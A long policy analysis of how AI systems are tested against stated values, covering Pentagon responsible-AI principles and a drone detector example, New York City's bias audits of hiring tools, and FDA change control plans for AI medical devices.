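Testers can often spot the cause in the training data. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center has developed a tool called CODEX that lists which combinations of conditions a data set contains. Five types of civilian vehicle in four districts make 20 combinations. If all the minibus images come from one district, three combinations are missing and coverage is 85%. CODEX can also show how well a model performs on each combination. But it can only find gaps in recorded features, so it would miss this one if nobody had noted which district each image came from.

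If the rule only required equal rates, a developer could comply by making the detector worse in the north. A separate maximum for each district avoids that, although it still allows some difference between districts.

Some risk will remain, and a named person should accept it. Under CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a project records the risk left after its countermeasures, identifies who is responsible for each risk, and discusses with an authorizing official what the system needs to get permission to operate. The project has to work out who answers for harm to civilians. Percentages may not mean much to the person accepting the risk, so the test report should give numbers of vehicles as well. If 500 minibuses a day drive through the southern district, a rate of 8% means 40 are wrongly marked each day, and even the permitted 2% means 10.

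### Which steps need a known use

Even the first step, naming the harm, depends on how people will use the system. Suppose a relief agency buys the same drone to find vehicles stranded by a flood. A false alarm now wastes a short flight, while a miss may leave a family on a roof. Meeting the "equitable" principle would then require a limit on misses in each district, and the limit on false alarms could be much looser.

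A supplier can measure errors before it has a customer, and it can test whether a drone is "governable" by timing how quickly an operator regains control. But it can't decide what the drone should do after losing its radio link until it knows where the drone will be used. Flying home may be safest over farmland, but near an enemy it could reveal where the unit is based.

The limits and the acceptance of risk also have to wait until the use is known. An official who accepts ten wrongly marked minibuses a day in one district has not accepted the same error rate in a city where 20,000 pass. CDAO asks projects to consider the risks of using a system for something other than its original purpose. A stricter rule would require projects to revisit the first step whenever the use changes, because a new use can change which error causes harm.

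### Starting with the people affected

The Pentagon's method begins with five values that apply to every project. IEEE 7000-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, instead provides a process for identifying which values matter in each project. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists the standard as one of the toolkit's sources, along with DIU's worksheets and the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

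A team following the standard first works out what the system will do, where, and whom it could affect. The drone could affect its crew and the people who live under its flight path. The team then asks the people affected, or their representatives, what they value, and ranks the answers. Villagers might care about false markings, but they might also object to cameras over their courtyards, which none of the five Pentagon principles mentions.

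The team turns the ranked values into requirements that engineers can implement. Respect for privacy might become a rule that the drone deletes images of homes within an hour unless they show a military vehicle. The team looks for ways the design could still violate each value, and changes the design to reduce those risks. Throughout, it keeps a record that shows others how a value led to a particular feature.

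This is a management-based standard, so two careful teams could set different limits for similar drones. The process also has to start with a context of use. The maker of a general-purpose detector could describe likely uses, but each buyer would have to repeat much of the work.

The consultation step is especially difficult in war. A project team can't hold a workshop with civilians in a district that the enemy controls, and it may not know which district the drone will fly over. It could talk to aid organisations, military lawyers and people from the region, but they would be guessing at other people's values. Somebody must also settle disagreements about how to rank values, and if the developer does it, the people consulted may have little influence on the result.

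The Defense Innovation Unit found that IEEE, NIST, the International Organization for Standardization and others had published standards for responsible AI that companies could follow, but that the Department of Defense had not said which of them matched its own guidance.

### Measuring how hard a situation is

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried a more quantitative approach in a programme called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. It does not build weapons. Its research teams work on software that generates many variations of a scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty.

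For the drone, the easiest scenario might be a lorry alone on a desert road. Harder ones could add a school bus, then uncertain markings on the lorry, then a failing radio link. Rating scenarios by difficulty would make test results easier to compare, because a system that behaves acceptably in 95% of easy scenarios may be worse than one that does so in 85% of hard ones.

However, the rating depends on values. One officer may think danger to a friendly patrol makes a scenario harder than danger to a bus, and another may think the opposite. Researchers could ask separate panels of commanders, lawyers and ethicists to rank the same scenarios. If the panels disagreed, a single score would hide a choice about whose safety matters more. Agreement would at least give testers a common scale, though the ranking could still be wrong.

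Such a scale would suit a buyer who doesn't yet know where a system will be used. The department could fix the scenarios and the rating method in advance without setting a pass mark, and a commander could later decide how difficult a situation the system may handle without help.

### Whether a system can fail a principle

A principle that asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is hard for a project to fail. The department's specialists saw this problem early, and CDAO's 2022 fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* describes the principles as necessary but not sufficient.

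The toolkit tries to make projects more specific. CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment*, its main list of questions, asks whether every requirement and concern has "benchmarks of success and failure". A team that answers properly will have set benchmarks its project can fail, but it also has an interest in choosing ones the project can meet. CDAO planned to add suggested benchmarks and metrics for common models and uses to later versions. Reviewers could then compare a team's choices with CDAO's suggestions for widespread tasks such as vehicle detection.

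Ethics also risks becoming a checklist. One of CDAO's *Examples of statements of concern* deals with the accidental disclosure of sensitive data. Under "measurement", it proposes software to monitor the risk that someone could re-identify people in the data, but it sets no numerical limit for that risk. A team could complete a whole assessment by naming tools in this way without setting any limits.

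DIU's trial suggests that a checklist's usefulness depends largely on the expertise of the person who reviews the answers. The reviewers noticed the thin responses because they knew the technology, and DIU described their expertise as integral to the guidelines' success. An office without such reviewers could accept the same worksheets and learn very little from them.

Deciding who has the authority to set the test criteria is a harder problem. A tester can establish that the drone wrongly marks 8% of minibuses in the south. Suppose that reducing this to 2% would make it miss six more enemy vehicles in every hundred. Testers have no mandate to decide whether to accept that exchange, which is a decision about soldiers' and civilians' lives.

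Testers may not need to settle ethical questions themselves if somebody else does so first. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center proposes turning its findings into functional requirements, which testers could then check like any others. Razin and Alexander add that different people need different evidence. An operator needs to know when the system can be expected to work, while the public may care more about whether it is fair. Testers can report both kinds of evidence without deciding how much each concern should count.

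This reply fails if nobody wrote a requirement. A tester who then reports that a system is inequitable will seem to be giving an opinion, which a programme manager can easily dismiss. Manual 5000.101 makes CDAO responsible for issuing guidance on how to define testable requirements for the principles, so a lot depends on whether that office has the staff to do it.

### An office with three of its ten posts filled

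In February 2026, the CDAO division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to a GAO review reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The ten posts included an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

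According to GAO's review, published on 14 October 2026, CDAO provides guidance and the armed services and agencies carry it out. A 2022 plan set 64 tasks for putting the principles into practice, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

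GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one AI use each, between June and August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question about the selected use | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's responsible AI tenets? | Four respondents said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
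| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

The tenets, such as governance, are six priority areas for carrying out the principles, so these answers do not show directly how many systems lacked a requirement for a principle like equity. Ten cases can't represent the 378 uses the department had counted by February, but they do show that missing requirements are a real problem. The Marine Corps added that responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

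The survey and the council's long break both came before Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, so it can't have caused them. The vacancies are harder to attribute. In August 2025 the department had CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary, and some analysts feared that this would bury its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had helped the office "to move much more quickly". That may be true of delivering AI, but the staffing figures suggest that work on responsible AI has not benefited in the same way.

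GAO recommended that CDAO set out the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. As EconoTimes notes, both remained open in late October and had no completion date.

### How the 2026 memorandum redefined responsible AI

While the office was short of staff, the department changed how it presented responsible AI. The 2022 plan described it as a way to speed up adoption, because people would use systems sooner if they had reason to trust them. In January 2026 the Department of War put the topic under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

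Hegseth's memorandum bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. It also requires the department to use models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for purchases. The department's acquisition chief had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. CDAO also had to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

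The memorandum does not mention the five principles, so it neither repeals nor confirms them. A toolkit page that uses the department's new name still describes the CDAO tool as putting the "DoW AI Ethical Principles" into practice. The toolkit's front page now expands RAI as "Reliable Artificial Intelligence", while other pages keep "Responsible".

Objectivity and equity overlap for a language model that answers questions about history or politics, but they have little in common for the drone. Its detector expresses no views, so it could not fail a test for ideology, yet it could still mark southern minibuses eight times as often as northern ones. A programme that replaced the older equity principle with the new objectivity benchmark would no longer test for that fault.

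The memorandum sets the property to be tested and leaves the metric and pass mark to CDAO. Parts of the property are easy to measure, because a tester can ask a model for the range of a missile and check the answer. It is harder to measure when good sources disagree, for example about the number of civilian deaths in a battle. A benchmark that accepted only one figure would penalise a model for reporting the disagreement, even though that may be the most accurate answer.

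The case for "any lawful use" is that laws and elected governments, rather than a company's terms of service, should decide what an army may do. A unit also needs to know that its software will stay available throughout a lawful mission. But a supplier may restrict a use because its model isn't reliable enough for it, and the supplier often knows the model's weaknesses better than the buyer.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the department because it wanted to keep limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Bot Mutiny reported that in October 2026 Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case.

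The clause is also hard to reconcile with the "reliable" principle, which calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within them. A contract for any lawful use allows far more than testers can have examined, since nobody can list every lawful use. The department could resolve this by keeping the broad contract and approving the model for one tested task at a time, as its 2025 guidebook suggests for autonomous systems.

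More detailed purchasing guidance followed on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memorandum from John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy. The memorandum implements a 2025 order from President Trump and later White House budget office guidance, both of which cover language models across the federal government. The order requires models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. They must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which would allow an honest answer about disputed casualty figures.

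Buyers must comply, but they can adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. The guidance includes templates for choosing what a supplier must disclose, requesting it from bidders and writing it into the contract. The templates specify documents, and the order states the required property. Harper's account does not include a common test or a minimum score.

The guidance also acknowledges that the information available depends on how close the contractor is to the model's developer. A reseller may know little about how the developer trained the model or adjusted its answers. A military buyer dealing with such a reseller would have to put its own questions to the model before signing, and would need staff who can judge the answers.

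## New York City's fixed bias audit for hiring tools

The Pentagon lets each project decide what "equitable" means for its own system, but New York City requires everyone who audits hiring software to use the same calculation to test for bias by sex and race. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

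### Who needs an audit, and from whom

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, sort or recommend job applicants or employees seeking promotion, such as a program that ranks CVs. Employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

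The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm that decides whom to interview by giving the tool's CV score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60% needs no audit, but it would need one if it swapped the two weights.

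An auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use, but the employer remains responsible for making sure one is done.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in every audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

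If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Auditors calculate it for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and every combination of the two. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The city therefore fixed the property, the metric and part of the procedure, but it set no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's official FAQ, states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One worked example in the department's rule is a "culture fit" score with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and Local Law 144 would allow the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool.

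Other laws still prohibit discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the rule is not the legal definition of discrimination.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. Another example in the department's rule contains 23 ratios, and only the one for Native American or Alaska Native women is below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio.

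A small group can also distort other groups' results. In the "culture fit" example, two groups tie for the highest rate, and one of them consists of four men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had also scored above it and nothing else had changed, every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

### How pooling can cancel out two disparities

Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed records or has never used the tool. The employers do not have to be hiring for the same type of job, so one sample can include a bank's analysts and a supermarket's cashiers.

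The following invented figures show what can go wrong.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0.75, for women |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.67, for men |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) | 1.0 |

One employer selects women at less than four-fifths the rate of men, and the other does the reverse, yet both can publish an audit with a perfect ratio. A woman who applies to employer A learns nothing from the audit about her chances there.

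Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer has. Suppose employer C selects half of its applicants, 50 of 100 men and 10 of 20 women, while employer D selects a tenth, 2 of 20 men and 10 of 100 women. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, but women's combined selection rate is 0.38 times men's because most of the women applied to the employer that selects a smaller share of its applicants.

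The city allowed pooling because many employers have too few applicants for a reliable result. The gap at employer A is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many applicants, the standard error would be about 2, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. A better rule would probably require the employer's own figures next to the pooled ones, with a margin of error for each.

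### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. For many, they could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

They also criticise the use of the median, because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.33.

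Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all *x* missing people belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If the group has *n* known members, of whom the tool selected *s*, its true selection rate lies between

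*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

The example with 23 ratios leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The tool selected 47% of women (555 of 1,181) and 48% of men, for a published ratio of 0.98. If all 250 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, depending on how many of them were selected. In the real audits that gave the number of missing people, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The figure falls to 28% if the missing people resemble the known applicants in sex and race. The department forbids auditors to guess people's sex or race, which avoids errors from wrong guesses but leaves the ratios uncertain.

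The worst results came from the part of the procedure that the city did not specify. An auditor who has too few real records may use "test data", and the department set no requirements for this data so that best practices could develop. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough invented applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1.0, regardless of how the tool would score real people.

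Even the fixed formula did not produce uniform results. By definition, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

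### Why a missing audit proves little

Better audit calculations would not help with employers that publish no audit. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
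| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Employers can also email the notice to applicants, in which case the students would not have seen it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

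The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The 5% rate could be too high because the sample included some employers already known to have published audits, or too low because the students probably missed a few audits. None of this would change the conclusion that published audits are rare.

The published results may also be unusually good. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to withhold its audit, because the audit could help somebody sue it for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

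Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. This does not necessarily contradict Wright and colleagues, who counted single ratios rather than audits. An audit with 23 ratios can easily contain one low figure, especially for a small group. Gerchick and colleagues also collected more audits, over a period that ended a year later. Neither study can show how tools perform at employers that publish no audits.

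### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The department relies on complaints to find violations, although applicants can rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025.

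The department had also checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available. A prescribed calculation should be among the easiest requirements to check, but checking it still takes someone who knows what to look for. This result therefore weakens the claim that fixed tests are easy to enforce.

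The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. That study could provide evidence that the published audits lack.

In Illinois, amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require notice to applicants and ban the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Unlike Local Law 144, the amendments prohibit discrimination itself, but they leave employers to work out how to check for it.

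### What defenders of the law can say

The best defence of the law is that it was meant to produce information, since other laws already set the limits on discrimination. Before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how these tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one data set and find the errors in them because the city had required a common metric.

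Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also see some value in it. They think it is most likely to change hiring by making employers pause to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Stopping may reduce bias from algorithms, but nobody knows whether the human reviewers who replace the tools are fairer, because the law does not require an audit of human decisions.

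This defence answers the complaint about the missing pass mark better than the complaint about scope. The law depends on employers disclosing their audits, but it lets them decide whether it applies to them and gives those with bad results a reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the output, and would collect all the audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool.

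Those changes would not change the calculation, so the low number of audits is not an argument against requiring a fixed metric. The pooling rule, the median and the treatment of missing people are faults in the test itself, and employer A would still have had a ratio of 1.0 under perfect enforcement.

### Every metric contains a value judgement

A corrected impact ratio would still depend on the choice to count selections rather than rejections. If a tool selects 90% of men and 72% of women, the ratio is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the same tool rejects 28% of women and 10% of men, so women are nearly three times as likely to be rejected. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses suitable people, and it covers sex and race but not age or disability.

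*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about performance tests in general. It identifies four choices that look technical but depend on values: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Its main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

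Some invented figures show how much the first two choices matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 moles are melanomas. Test 1 misses 10 of them and raises 10 false alarms. Test 2 misses only one but raises 60 false alarms. A third "test" calls every mole healthy, like the broken vehicle detector that never raised an alarm.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 1 | 20 |
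| False alarms | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 93.9% | 98% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are real) | 50% | 24% | No alarms |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the shares correct among melanomas and healthy moles) | 74% | 94% | 50% |

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment as equally bad, so test 1 scores no higher than a program that never finds anything. That useless program does score poorly on F1, but test 1 still ranks above test 2. Balanced accuracy ranks test 2 higher. All these figures are correct, and a developer could honestly report whichever one favours its product.

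If λ is again the number of false alarms that somebody would accept to avoid one miss, the errors from test 1 total 10λ + 10, measured in false alarms, and those from test 2 total λ + 60. Test 2 is better if λ is more than about 5.6. Most patients would probably accept six extra check-ups to catch one melanoma, but a clinic with a long waiting list might hesitate, because each false alarm can delay somebody else's appointment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people object to ever weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. But a hospital that refuses to choose a value for λ still has to choose a test, and its choice will favour one error over the other.

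Choosing test images requires a similar judgement. Developers usually try to give the test set the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnic groups as the patients, but they can't match every combination unless they have a great many images. Otherwise they have to decide which groups to measure well, and they may miss a high error rate in one of the others.

The pass mark for software that checks moles depends on what it replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare a hospital that uses it instead of a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients with one that uses it to support family doctors who see the general public. In the first hospital, the software should do better than the dermatologists. In the second, a lower score may be enough, because without the software those patients would rely on a family doctor to notice the mole.

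## Approving future changes in advance: US medical devices

Before a company can sell mole-checking software as a medical device in the United States, it has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the software is for. The FDA can therefore judge test results against a known purpose, which military testers often can't do. But the company may want to retrain the model a few months later, which makes the FDA's job difficult.

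According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. A manufacturer generally has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a model that improves with each batch of new data could need a new filing every time. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting FDA approve a set of future changes together with the original device.

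### Intended use as a legal anchor

Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to a device already legally on sale, called a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

The intended use determines much of the test. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends test data that represent the intended patients and the places where staff will use the device. The data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. If the intended use includes children, the test set needs to include data from children.

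The intended use also helps FDA judge how much harm an error could do. One of the agency's hypothetical devices moves chest X-rays up a radiologist's queue if a feeding tube looks misplaced. If the device misses a misplaced tube, the radiologist still sees the image, but later. An intensive care alarm that misses a failing patient may leave that patient unattended.

### What the statute allows

In December 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit power to approve these plans through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new filing for a change consistent with its authorised plan.

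FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak model onto the market by promising to improve it later. A device that came through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

Under another clause, a company that uses a competitor's device as a predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Without this clause, a series of devices could each gain clearance by comparison with a version that no official had examined. A changed version can become a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later filing.

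The statute lets FDA require labels that keep users informed, notification if the device does not work as intended, and performance limits for the changes, though it does not set those limits itself.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's guidance gives the details. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps the three parts of the 2024 text.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer must also state whether people or software will install the updates, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

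The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the collection of new data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The evaluation section names the study design, the metrics, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria an update must meet. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

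In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Two changes that are harmless alone might interact badly, for example if one adds a new type of camera and the other retrains the model on images from the old type.

FDA also recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, a plan that allowed each update to perform one percentage point worse than the version before it could let performance fall ten points over ten updates without any update failing.

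### An illustrative plan

Suppose a company sells software that detects a disease in scans. The company's plan allows retraining on new scans if the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity stays at or above 0.87. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased patients that the software finds. The lower bound is the lowest true sensitivity that fits the test result reasonably well.

For a score *p* on *n* diseased patients, the normal approximation gives

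lower bound = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Update | Cases found | Sensitivity | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 460 of 500 | 0.92 | 0.896 | Released |
| B | 46 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.845 | Not released |

Update B may be just as good as update A, but 50 cases are too few to show it. At a score of 0.92, the company needs about 114 cases to pass. With a pass mark on the score alone, both updates would have passed, and a company would have benefited from running a small test that might go well by luck.

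The plan has to specify the formula as well as the limit. Some statisticians would calculate a one-sided bound, with 1.645 in place of 1.96. An update that finds 92 of 100 cases fails with the formula above, at 0.867, but passes with the one-sided version, at 0.875. Both versions use the normal approximation, which works badly for small samples and for scores near 1. If an update found 50 of 50 cases, the formula would give a lower bound of exactly 1, which would mean the software never misses a case. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, avoids this problem. It gives 0.893 for update A and 0.812 for update B, so neither decision changes.

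Repeated attempts weaken the rule. A model with a true sensitivity of only 0.87 has about a 3% chance of passing a test on 500 cases. If the company retrains it 20 times without improving it, and tests each version on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 50%. If the company reuses the same cases, they are no longer unseen. FDA asks manufacturers how they will deal with reuse, but it does not set a maximum number of attempts.

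The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, for the same reason as the braking standard.

A real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed a similar pattern. Fibresolve's original authorisation included its plan for future changes. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original statistical limits for both sensitivity and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that performance in each subgroup did not fall below the previous version's by more than an allowed margin.

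### A fixed method for a changing model

An authorised plan fixes all four elements of the test (property, metric, procedure and pass mark) before anyone knows how the next model will perform. The company in the example may still retrain the model on any suitable scans and, if the plan permits, change its architecture.

This resembles the management-based rules for meat processors, because the manufacturer writes the plan and proposes its own limits, but here FDA must agree to the plan before the manufacturer uses it. Although FDA's guidance isn't binding, the manufacturer must follow an authorised plan. If it doesn't, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

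Each product has its own limits, so two companies with similar software could have different pass marks. Buyers would then find it harder to compare their updates than with a common test. FDA might notice the difference, but only if its reviewers look at both files.

Because no official checks each update, much also depends on the manufacturer's own quality system. In the premarket approval route, FDA must refuse a plan if the manufacturing controls do not meet the agency's rules. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), written by lawyers who advise device companies, raises the possibility that FDA will also reject plans from firms with a record of poor design controls. That would be reasonable, because a firm that documents its changes badly is poorly suited to making them without supervision.

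### Changes that still need a review

FDA's guidance includes hypothetical devices that show where a plan stops. In each case the manufacturer already has an authorised plan.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new filing |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
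| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Feeding-tube software | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a subgroup of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |

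Intended use matters even if the skin software's versions for patients and doctors use the same model. A doctor can examine the mole and disagree with the result, but a patient who gets a reassuring result may not see a doctor at all.

In the ventilator example, the plan covers the change, but the manufacturer could not use the reference standard (the method for determining the correct answer) that it had promised. Sensitivity measured against a specialist panel may differ from sensitivity measured against a biopsy, so the old pass mark is no longer meaningful if the manufacturer replaces one with the other.

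A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its stated conditions and patient groups. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new filing.

### Few devices have plans

For *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 devices they found (5.4%) had predetermined change control plans.

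*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher rate, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 of the 43 plans would date from 2023 and 2025 combined. That is possible, but the two teams probably used different lists or definitions. In both studies, most devices had no plan.

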